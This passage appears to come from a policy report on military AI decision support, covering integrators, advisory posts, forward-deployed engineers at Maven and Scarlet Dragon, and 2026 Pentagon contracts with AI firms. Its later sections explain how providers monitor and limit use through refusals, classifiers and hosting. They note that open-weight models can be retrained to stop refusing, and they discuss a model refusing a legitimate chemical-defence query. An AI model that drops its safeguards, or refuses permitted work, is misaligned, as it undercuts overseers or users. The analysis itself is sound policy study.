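Harold Larnder, who had led the first section, at Fighter Command, wrote guidance for Coastal Command's scientists in 1943. He compared them to a court jester, who could say things to the king that nobody else could. A draft report meant only for the command could be blunt, but it had to be submitted with comments from the branches it criticised. If a study showed both the best way to use a device and that the command had been using it badly, Larnder advised rewriting the version for outsiders so that nobody could deduce the misuse. That protected the commander's trust, but a laboratory trying to improve the device might have learned more from the part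 he wanted to remove.

### People between the developer and the user

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) study integrators, who hold a similar position in present-day organisations. The paper concerns decisions to go to war, in which an AI system might do a senior analyst's work by setting out scenarios and recommending what to do.

Müller and colleagues divide the people involved into three groups. Developers have technical training but often little experience of politics or military work. Users are politicians, analysts and senior officers, most of whom trained in law, the humanities or the social sciences. Integrators have to understand both of the other groups. Ideally, integrators join before anyone builds the model, so they can tell users what is feasible and give developers the background they need. Later they connect the system to other sources of intelligence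 and make sure that users can interpret its output. Müller and colleagues call the integrators' role a "sandwich position". People rarely notice integrators who do the job well, and tend to blame the design or the user when something goes wrong.

A Japanese naval code of 1942 shows the harm that poor integration can do. American codebreakers suspected that the codeword AF meant the island of Midway. They broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese reported that AF was running low on water. This confirmed where the Japanese planned to attack. Müller and colleagues argue that, however good the code's mathematics, better training would have led its users to vary their codewords.

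Integrators may also see a problem and keep quiet about it. The users are often powerful, and the integrator may be a contractor whom they can overrule or dismiss. Müller and colleagues warn that differences in rank can produce "employee silence" at every stage, from the first plans to maintenance. They infer this from the structure of the job and have no interviews or case records to show how often it happens. Their example of power overriding expertise is Congress buying Abrams tanks the Army did not want, which is a different situation from an engineer being afraid to contradict a general. Such silence is still plausible in an organisation where most people outrank the contractor.

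The paper organises responsible integration under ten "pillars", with questions for each group. Müller and colleagues also draw on their work with mathematicians and AI specialists to rate how well each group usually copes. The table summarises the integrator's questions and names the groups that received the lowest of the three ratings.

| Pillar | What the integrator should ask | Lowest rating |
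| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Initialisation | Can and should we integrate this product? | Developers |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Do we, our superiors and our suppliers understand the decision and our own biases? | Developers |
| 3. Handling data and development | Did we and our suppliers obtain the data properly, and do we keep them secure? | Users |
| 4. Data manipulation and output inference | Can suppliers process the data well, and can users handle the output? | Users |
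| 5. Interpretation of the problem and its solution | What does the system optimise, and whom does that affect? | Users |
| 6. Communication and documentation | Does our record of the work reach those who need it? | None |
| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | Could anyone show that our work is wrong? Does the system's influence feed back into its data? | Developers |
| 8. Explainability and safe AI | Can we explain, monitor and maintain the system? | None |
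| 9. Technical artefacts and processes have politics | What are the non-technical effects, and how do we earn trust? | Developers |
| 10. Emergency response strategies | What will we do if it fails, and do we have peers we can talk to freely? | Developers, integrators |

Developers and users have different weaknesses, so an integrator can provide what each lacks. Integrators get the lowest rating only for emergencies, where one question is whether they have anyone they can talk to freely.

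Müller and colleagues propose compulsory induction training designed for integrators. They also want organisations to require facilitated discussions between integrators and users while a system is being installed and during long-term maintenance. Minimum standards would define integrators' responsibilities and include accountability rules, ideally shared by allies. They argue that integrators' contracts and standing should reflect how critical the job is to safety.

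The discussions seem like the best way to get contractors to speak up, because a contractor risks less by speaking at a compulsory meeting than by asking to see a general. But a facilitator who works for the same general may not help much. None of the proposals gives integrators the power to stop the use of a system.

Not all of this applies to operations. States seldom go to war, usually face a new enemy each time, and cannot know what would have happened otherwise. A targeting cell, by contrast, makes many similar decisions and can check some of them, for instance by sending a drone to look at a flagged truck. Müller and colleagues also doubt that designers can learn much by testing two versions of a screen on a handful of political leaders, but Maven has more than enough users for such a test.

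The difference in training between developers and users carries over to a headquarters, as does the risk that advisers will stay silent, which may well be greater there than among ministers' advisers. Choosing a course of action lies somewhere in between, since the staff can see how their plan turned out but not how the rejected plans would have turned out.

### The posts that exist now

Armed forces have created several posts that do part of an adviser's job. The table sets four of them beside the legal adviser.

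| Post | Main tasks | Reporting line | Power to stop a use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal adviser | Advise on the law of armed conflict | Commander, sometimes also the ministry's lawyers | None; the commander decides |
| Chief technology officer, US Central Command | Advise on technology, help existing teams, try out new tools | Advises the commander | No separate power in the public description |
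| US Army AI officer | Bring AI into the Army's work | Depends on the post the officer fills | Depends on the post |
| UK responsible AI senior officer | Oversee governance, assurance and training | Own organisation; yearly statements go to the ministry's second permanent secretary | Not assigned to this officer by name |
| Detachment 201 officer | Advise part-time on technology and industry | Advises senior Army leaders | None; the Army says they are not decision-makers |

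**Command technology officers.** Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer at Central Command, described the post in a CSIS panel discussion, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Moore advised the commander on which technologies to try, helped teams that were already doing good work, and dealt with the early problems of new tools so that the rest of the command didn't have to. Most projects had to produce something within 12 months. The job varies between organisations. The Navy's chief technology officer, for instance, reported to its chief information officer.

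Moore's team ran a series of software exercises called Digital Falcon Oasis, in which staff tried tools and reported problems to the engineers. At first the two groups seemed to speak different languages, and Moore's team had to translate. With practice the staff learned to give blunt feedback, and engineers brought back improved versions about every 90 days. Few of the other posts have as concrete a record of getting users' feedback to engineers. But Moore judged tools by whether they saved users time, made them safer or made them more effective, and users can easily tell that a tool is fast without knowing how often it is wrong.

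On 31 October 2025, the US Army created 49B, a career field for AI and machine-learning officers. Officers with a few years of service could apply from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and those selected were due to move into the field by 1 October (DefenseScoop, 2025). It was unclear how many the Army wanted. An Army spokesman called them "in-house experts" who would help integrate AI across the Army's warfighting functions (Association of the United States Army, *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*). They receive graduate-level training and practical experience.

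An officer's authority comes from the post rather than the specialty, which only certifies what the officer knows. A 49B officer in a targeting cell could therefore become a technical adviser in practice, while one with the same training in a software office might never meet a commander.

The UK has gone furthest in writing duties down. The Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, requires each major defence organisation to appoint a responsible AI senior officer (RAISO). This officer must ensure that AI projects have proper assurance and that somebody manages the risks when ethics and military effectiveness conflict. If a system moves from a development organisation to an operational one, the operational organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. RAISOs or their delegates must also satisfy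 themselves that foreign-made AI meets British policy.

Who gives approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary (a very senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to defence-level bodies such as the investment committee, and moderate or minor ones stay within the organisation.

The directive also requires a halt if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. This rule is stronger than any in the public descriptions of the American posts, but it does not name the person who must act. That person is unlikely to be the RAISO, because the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the role as "strategic and facilitative,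 not operational or technical". RAISOs do not test systems or take responsibility for deploying them.

Seventeen organisations had RAISOs by October 2025, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Some had also appointed working-level responsible AI officers, like those CSET recommended, who can raise problems with the RAISO. The ministry considers this a successful model. These officers are closer than the RAISOs to what a targeting cell needs.

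### Executives in uniform

The Army's Detachment 201 recruits technology executives as part-time reserve officers. Its first members, commissioned in June 2025, included Palantir's Shyam Sankar and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Three more joined in June 2026, including Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. All became lieutenant colonels.

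The technology executives commissioned into the Army's Detachment 201 advise senior Army leaders and sometimes spend time with units. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the first group worked on munitions supply chains and on applying self-driving car technology to aerial and maritime robots. The group also helped plan how to send software developers to operational units.

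Their companies sell to the Army, which raises an obvious concern about conflicts of interest. In June 2025 Military.com ran a story headlined *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves*. An Army spokesperson replied that the executives would not make acquisition decisions and that the Army had no interest in favouring a company. The trade site Army Technology argued that the executives would still learn early what the Army wanted and could steer purchases towards their own firms, and objected that no formal mechanism existed to vet or limit their influence.

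That last point no longer holds, at least according to the Army's account in June 2026. Members must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests, file a financial disclosure and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from selecting vendors. These are serious limits, but outsiders can't check how well they work because the disclosures are confidential. Executives who recuse themselves also still know what the Army's leaders have said about their plans.

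The rules also limit what the detachment can contribute to decision support. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not deal with any AI programme as a reservist and had instead helped with talent management. The Army therefore can't use him as an adviser on Maven, although he probably knows more about it than anyone else in the detachment.

Miller argued that units respond differently to someone in uniform who shares their risks. Many of the wartime scientists overseas found that a uniform made it easier to move around near the front, but the head of one Mediterranean section said wearing one made it harder to talk to lower ranks as equals. A lieutenant colonel may have the same difficulty talking to a junior analyst who knows which flags are wrong.

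### How far the comparison with lawyers holds

No treaty requires a commander to have a technical adviser, and ignoring one does not in itself break any rule. Both could change, since many states hired military lawyers before Article 82 of Additional Protocol I obliged them to, because the law had become too complicated for commanders to manage alone. Software may be reaching the same point. However, a technical adviser's knowledge of a model may be out of date after the next update, whereas the rules on proportionality that a lawyer learned ten years ago still apply.

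Advisers are also scarce. The RAISOs said their most significant challenge was a shortage of qualified people, and some experts were supporting RAISOs on top of their ordinary jobs. The wartime record is somewhat encouraging, since Coastal Command's section never had more than about 25 members, and a few people can find an error that affects every unit, as Williams did. But they can't sit beside every analyst on every shift or answer every question before a strike. They also have to be in place early enough. The RAF's Middle East section reached full strength only after the battle of El Alamein, when the campaign had passed the stage where the section could have helped most.

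Low rank may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Blackett's successors were junior to many of the officers they advised, but they could go straight to the commander. A captain with the same access could probably do more good than a colonel who has to go through three staff branches. An adviser's usefulness still depends on the commander. According to the official history, relations between scientists and staff depended largely on the commander-in-chief's attitude.

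An adviser who knows only what the vendor provides will tend to repeat the vendor's claims. Company engineers who work beside a unit know more about the software, but their employer sells it. The adviser can partly avoid this problem by measuring results locally. Williams could see that depth charges were failing without the manufacturer's opinion. In the market town, an adviser who knew nothing about the model's training could count the flags that analysts had rejected after a second look and find that about two-thirds were wrong. This works only if somebody checks the flags carefully, and the adviser still has to learn from the company what the next version will do.

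Advisers may also make a decision look sound after others have already made it. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, though it was no more accurate. A targeting cell might likewise trust its software more if an officer says that experts have approved it. The British system carries some of this risk because organisations report on their own governance. But the ministry requires auditable evidence for what they report, and people who must write down their reasons find it harder to approve something they have not examined.

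A commander could apply the same discipline to a single operation. Before a unit used a detector in a new area, the adviser would record the share of flags expected to be correct, the evidence for that estimate and the conditions under which the unit should stop using the detector. The commander could overrule the adviser, as a commander can overrule a lawyer, but only in writing. Most of this work would happen before the operation, since there may be little time for advice once a target appears.

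## Company engineers who work alongside units

A forward-deployed engineer is a company engineer who works beside the customer's users and, unlike an adviser on the commander's staff, can change the software to meet the users' needs. The engineer may already be in the building and able to explain what the next version will do.

### From a complaint to a new version

Suppose an analyst notices after a snowfall that a detector has started labelling farm trailers as rocket launchers. The analyst shows the engineer the screen and notes the time, the sensor and the software version. The engineer runs the same images through the same version. If the error recurs, the model is probably at fault. If it doesn't, the cause may be the data feed or a setting somebody changed on the last shift.

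This is much easier on site. Classified images can't leave the network, so an engineer at head office without a security clearance might never see the trailers.

Changing a setting may take an afternoon, but retraining the model on winter images takes longer. Another company may have to do the retraining, because the engineer on site often works for the integrator rather than the model's developer. The unit then tests the new version on the images that caused the errors and on others, since a change that stops the model from mistaking other objects for launchers could also make it miss real ones.

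A quick retest in which a detector flags none of 20 civilian vehicles is weak evidence that the engineer has fixed it. A detector that still wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilian vehicles, as in the invented market town, has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of flagging none of the 20.

This process works best for problems that users can see, such as a slow map, a missing feature or a task that takes nine clicks, because they can tell when the problem is fixed. Wrong labels are harder to handle because somebody has to find out what the object really was.

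Company engineers who work alongside units are poorly placed to resolve doubts about whether a unit should use the software for a particular purpose. They have no fault to reproduce and usually no authority over how the unit uses the product. A repair can even make such a doubt harder to see. For example, if analysts complain about a list cluttered with "possible military vehicles", an engineer might merge that category with "military vehicles". The list would be easier to use, but the commander could no longer see which entries were uncertain.

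### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in this way, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the process. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the exercises.

In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised the targeting cycle, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. Companies developed, tested and released software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they soon learned whether a change had worked. Flexible research contracts let the officers set goals for each cycle instead of fixing detailed requirements in advance. At least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. The integrator, ECS Federal, brought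 companies in and dropped them as needs changed, and sometimes several companies competed on the same task.

Field engineers sat with soldiers and marines, taught them the system and asked which features were useful or frustrating. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. They believed being close to users helped them make better changes faster.

In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who quickly improved its performance across different conditions. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is encouraging because it means the operators were checking the output and felt free to reject it.

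The arrangement relied on unusual officers. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps's artillery, understood gunnery, AI and Army contracting, and kept introducing engineers to soldiers who had problems to solve. The corps's commander, General Erik Kurilla, judged progress by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether the software met development milestones. This let the team change direction, although a measure of efficiency may not include how often the wrong targets are chosen.

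The staffing comparison that CSIS cites, about 20 people against more than 2,000, comes from this study. Probasco gives no method for the comparison and doesn't say what measure of performance the two cells shared. One cell was in an exercise and the other was at war. They were about 20 years apart, so better sensors and networks may explain some of the difference. It is unclear whether the 20 included any company engineers. The corps was a partner in the research project and supplied data from the system.

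Maven probably saved a lot of labour, because it replaced a manual process of collecting data, matching munitions and seeking permission. But a planner shouldn't assume that a headquarters can cut its targeting staff by 99 per cent.

According to the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon), Scarlet Dragon has grown from a tabletop exercise in a basement in 2020 to three events a year. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C". A representative of NATO's military headquarters told Janes that the alliance bought its own version in 2025 without a competition, after a procurement that took only six months.

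Maven's growth makes the corps's method hard to copy. At one engineer for every 20 users, its more than 100,000 users would need over 5,000 engineers. Most units will have to rely on what others have already learned, such as how to solve the weather problem, and the Pentagon has not been good at sharing those lessons. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, according to CSIS.

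### Ukraine and Israel

In Ukraine, developers often hear directly from front-line units. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began developing Delta, a digital battlefield map that the defence ministry later took over. Drone makers talk to the crews who fly their products, so they can quickly learn when Russian jamming has defeated a radio link. Ukrainian developers see real enemy countermeasures, which have to be imitated in an exercise like Scarlet Dragon.

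Ukrainian units also have some power over suppliers. They earn points for strikes confirmed on video and can spend them on equipment in an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, so a manufacturer that ignores complaints may lose orders. But the points reward successful strikes, not decisions to hold fire, so they do little to encourage reports about doubtful targets. The comparison with Maven is also imperfect because many of these products are weapons, and a crew can usually see that a drone has missed, while an analyst may never find out that a label was wrong.

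In Israel, a company engineer may also be a soldier. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Unit 8200, the country's signals intelligence unit, had developed AI tools during the Gaza war with help from reservists who worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta. Such reservists understand both the technology and the military, and can see secret material without a special contract.

However, employees' reserve service does not create a channel between the company and the army. Google told the newspaper that its employees' work as reservists was not connected to the company. Secrecy may prevent a reservist who discovers a weakness in a commercial model from reporting it to their employer. The employer also may not learn what the unit uses its products for.

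### What OpenAI promised in February 2026

Most of the engineers in these examples worked for integrators or for companies that made one part of a system. OpenAI, which trains the underlying models, promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to send its own engineers with security clearances to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Alignment researchers study whether a model behaves as people intend. Their involvement could give a model developer the direct contact with headquarters staff that seems to be missing from the Maven supply chain.

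In military discussions, a person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before a machine can take it. OpenAI expects its researchers to help improve the systems over time, but does not claim that they will approve any actions. It presents its staff's involvement as additional assurance that the Pentagon will respect the company's limits on use.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes over 400 pages of contract papers that the Pentagon released because of a lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section.

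The table separates what these sources make public from what they leave open.

| Question | Public | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where can the staff work? | Engineers can go to combatant commands and to service and theatre components | How many have gone, and whether safety researchers go with them |
| What can they see? | The company may receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats | Whether staff see users' requests, the model's answers or the results of strikes |
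| Whom can they tell? | The company briefs the Pentagon on model performance and forecasts risks | Whether a safety researcher can go directly to a commander, or discuss a secret problem with colleagues who lack clearance |
| Can they stop a use? | OpenAI controls its technical safeguards and could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it | Whether any individual can pause a use during an operation |

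The briefings and risk forecasts come from agreements that the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this doesn't prove that their arrangements are weaker. When The Intercept published its account, the Pentagon had not released their contracts for classified networks.

At least one term is in dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, in one released document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

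OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting in March 2026 that the Pentagon would listen to the company's expertise on how the technology could be applied but did not want its opinions on whether particular military actions were good ideas, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He mentioned the strikes on Iran and the operation in Venezuela and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

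Technical advice and operational opinion can be hard to tell apart. If a researcher warns that a model can't reliably judge whether a building is still in military use, that is a technical finding, but it also gives a commander who is about to approve a strike on such a building a reason to wait. Commanders would probably listen more readily to OpenAI's staff if the staff described the error and let the commander draw the conclusion, but they can do this only if they know what the model is being used for.

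OpenAI's practical work with armed forces is growing. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) with the company's help during an exercise in November 2026.

### Sales and dependence

An engineer who works beside a unit learns what it might buy next. Probasco found that some companies worked on Maven before they had a contract, or at a loss, and argues that this disproves the idea that they only wanted money. Employees spoke with pride about supporting the soldiers and may well have meant it, but an early loss can also be a good investment. Palantir started on Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

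Engineers' natural tendency to look for a software solution is a greater risk than lying. When a detector performs poorly in a market town, an engineer is more likely to suggest a new version than to tell the commander to stop using it there. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and called for independent assessment. The Maven programme partly addressed this problem by hiring a separate company, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously.

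Companies also seek influence at much higher levels. In November 2026, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier, to advise its partners on national security. Gwanhoo Lee of American University saw the hire as part of an effort to strengthen OpenAI's relationship and business with the government (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). A field engineer's warning could therefore affect a relationship the company's senior people are trying to build.

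Good engineers can also make a unit more dependent on their employer. Every adjustment that fits the software to the unit's habits gives the unit another reason not to switch. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) point out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. They argue that renting the technology limits the military's ability to oversee it, and they want the government to rebuild its own expertise despite the initial cost.

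Scarlet Dragon's organisers could compare competing vision models from several companies and replace the weaker ones. The interface and workflow software is much harder to replace because everybody has learned to use it. The Pentagon had a similar problem with language models, and Michael admitted that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" before its break with Anthropic.

In section 6602 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms that reduce their dependence on proprietary information. Tech Policy Press notes that the section does not require the agencies to use those terms.

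### Who defines a threat

A contractor may also control the categories that a military platform uses to describe the battlefield to a commander. Software engineers call a structured set of categories and relationships an ontology. It might define which vehicles count as threats or when a unit counts as ready.

Kamien (2026) argues in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that contractors own many of these definitions and can change them without military review. In one of Kamien's examples, the designers of a warning system set its threshold using a different enemy in a different region. An experienced analyst recognises preparations for an attack, but the system shows green. If the contractor keeps the definitions secret, the analyst can't show the commander which assumption is wrong.

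AI coding tools could make this worse. A tool that tidies a program might merge two categories because they look redundant, even though military doctrine treats them differently. This would resemble the change in the invented example of "possible military vehicles", except that no user would have asked for it.

Kamien runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming services, and acknowledges an interest in the outcome of defence contracts. Palantir's description supports part of the argument. Palantir developed what it calls the Defense Ontology, drawing on its work with the armed services and combatant commands. It says it continually modifies the data types that other companies' applications use, but does so "alongside the Services". Military staff therefore take part in the work, though this doesn't establish that they can veto a change.

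Kamien proposes a Joint Ontology Board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars. It would approve definitions and thresholds and require a record of every change. Important entries would have an expiry date. If a database listed a building as a military facility, planners could not use the entry to plan a strike until someone had checked that the building had not become a school.

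The defence act for fiscal 2026 created a less powerful body, the Data Ontology Governance Working Group. Section 1504 sets it up for the whole Pentagon to improve data sharing and decision-making, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The summary mentions no power to block a contractor's changes. Kamien wrote in March 2026 that the new framework was still at an early stage and did not yet cover the command platforms that most needed it.

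### When an engineer becomes part of an attack

The duty of distinction protects civilians only while they take no direct part in the fighting. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on this rule distinguishes building up a force's general capacity, which normally includes designing or maintaining equipment, from contributing directly to a particular military operation, which includes passing on tactical intelligence for a specific attack.

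An engineer who retrains a detector between exercises is probably not taking a direct part in hostilities. This is less clear if the engineer changes a threshold during an operation so that analysts can find a particular convoy before a strike. Even an engineer who does only routine maintenance may be working in a headquarters that the enemy can lawfully attack.

A commander could reduce the legal risk by letting engineers make changes only between operations and having soldiers adjust the settings during them. The soldiers would need enough training to do that safely, and some repairs would have to wait until the operation ended. If a fault made the output unreliable, the unit would have to switch off the affected function until an engineer could repair it.

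## Contract terms and technical safeguards

A company can also limit how a military customer uses its product without having engineers on site. It can write rules into a contract, train a model to refuse some requests, or keep the model on servers it controls. These methods are much cheaper than sending people to units, and they apply to every user at once. But the company learns little from most of them about what its users are doing.

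### Limits that work from a distance

A usage policy is a provider's list of what customers may and may not do with its product, and the provider can rewrite it at any time. The Intercept recounts that OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped a ban on technology for weapons and surveillance a year later. A limit in a contract is harder to change because both parties have signed it, but the provider can't object to a breach until it finds out about it.

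Technical safeguards can work without anyone reporting a breach. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, and a refusal takes effect in seconds, even on a computer with no connection to the company. However, the model has only the text it receives, so it may refuse a chemical-defence officer who is planning an evacuation and asks how a nerve agent spreads. Mistakes like this may partly explain the disputed request for "minimal refusal rates" that Biddle reported.

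A classifier is a separate model that blocks or flags requests or answers that seem to break a rule. Its owner can update it without retraining the main model. With cloud-only hosting, the model stays on central servers and users reach it over a network, so whoever runs the servers can count requests, change the filters or cut off access. The provider may also have the right to terminate the contract.

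The table describes typical arrangements, which a particular contract may change.

| Method | What the provider learns | Speed | On a classified network | If another company resells the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | Nothing, unless someone reports a breach | Days or longer | Outsiders are less likely to notice a breach | The reseller's contract may set other rules |
| Contract limit | Whatever the customer has agreed to report | Months or years in a dispute | Only cleared staff can examine the evidence | The limit reaches users only if the reseller's contract repeats it |
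| Trained refusals | Nothing, unless it receives the logs | Seconds | Refusals still work | Refusals still work, but the reseller's instructions may affect them |
| Classifier | Which requests looked suspicious, if it receives the logs | Seconds to block, longer to investigate | Cleared staff must read the flags | The reseller may control the filters |
| Cloud-only hosting | How much customers use, and sometimes what for | Minutes to cut off access | The government may control the servers | The reseller or cloud host may control access |
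| Termination | Nothing new | Weeks or months | A replacement needs security approval first | The developer may have to end its deal with the reseller |

Resale determines which contract applies. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that when a model reaches users through an integrator, its use may be governed by a commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer rather than by the developer's own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had both kinds of arrangement at once, since it had its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon and Claude was also inside Palantir's Maven.

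Pentagon guidance from October 2026 acknowledges that contractors closer to a model's developer can generally give the buyer more information about the model (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Developers of open-weight models have the least control over how their models are used, since a customer can run the model anywhere and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The Pentagon's suppliers now include Reflection, a startup that DW describes as a maker of open-source AI.

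### What a classifier can see

Classifiers check every request, but when nearly all requests are innocent, most of the alarms are false, as with the vehicle detector in the market town. This limits how much companies can learn from classifiers about the way their systems are used.

If 100 of every million requests break a rule, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 95 forbidden requests and 9,999 permitted ones. Blocking every flagged request would leave those 9,999 permitted requests unanswered, some of them perhaps during an operation. If the classifier only reports flagged requests, security-cleared staff have to read more than 10,000 of them to find the 95 forbidden ones.

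The actual volume is larger. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the Pentagon's count of 1.3 million employees who had written tens of millions of prompts in five months.

Company staff may not be allowed to read the flagged requests. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a contract clause with an "eyes off" standard that limits human review of government data (Subject to Inquiry, 2026). Under a similar rule at the Pentagon, a company could run a classifier but could not check whether its flags were right.

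Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would lack the context to identify its purpose. An analyst might ask a model which of 40 buildings had military vehicles outside last week. The request would look the same whether the answer was meant to help an aid convoy avoid those buildings or a targeting cell strike them. Classifiers are therefore better at enforcing bans on subjects, such as making nerve agents, than bans on purposes. Most of the limits that AI companies have negotiated with the Pentagon concern purposes.

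### The terms of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. This language lets the military use a product for any purpose the law permits. Anthropic refused to give up its own limits on use, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

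On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The full contracts remain secret. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms and complained that Congress had received no substantive details.

OpenAI has published its main contract terms, but Google has not. Most of what outsiders know about Google's April agreement comes from The Information. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* and techyes' *Google pentagon classified ai deal* both rely on its reporting.

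| Subject | Hegseth's order, January | OpenAI, February and March | Google, April, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | "any lawful use" | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No specific limit | Not "intentionally" of US persons and nationals | Should not serve mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No specific limit | Model will not "independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control | Not "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
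| Safety filters | Models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military use | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Company's remedy | None mentioned | May terminate after a breach | No "right to control or veto" lawful decisions |
| Hosting | Not specified | Cloud only | Includes access through an API, a software connection to the model |

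The main difference between the contracts is that Google has to help loosen its filters if the Pentagon wants this, while OpenAI can refuse, at least on paper. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) therefore describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, as writing that Google "can't veto usage".

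OpenAI's limits on use are weaker than they appear. Tillipman argues that they refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets, so the two sides agree on the limits only until the government changes its interpretation. The word "intentionally" in the limits gives the Pentagon more latitude. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages and the summary includes a profile of an American who wrote to the suspect, the Pentagon could say it never intended to monitor the American.

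OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published excerpts only partly support this. The sentence on testing cites the directive on autonomy in weapons with its 2023 date, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The question became practical in June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

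Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is also relevant to OpenAI's control of its filters. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, "disable or degrade" it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If OpenAI updated a classifier and the model began refusing more requests, an official could call that degrading the system. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including contracts where the company is a subcontractor, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets this as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use.

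In March, Tillipman asked which term would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use. Hegseth's order and Trump's memorandum suggest that the government expects its needs to come first. Altman seems to know that the arrangement depends on goodwill. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

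### What the limits leave out

OpenAI's published limits apply when a model directs a weapon or takes over a decision that requires a person's approval. A decision-support system does neither, so if a model recommends a school as a target based on old data and an officer approves the strike, that use does not breach OpenAI's terms. Google's reported wording would probably allow it too, if the officer's oversight counted as "appropriate".

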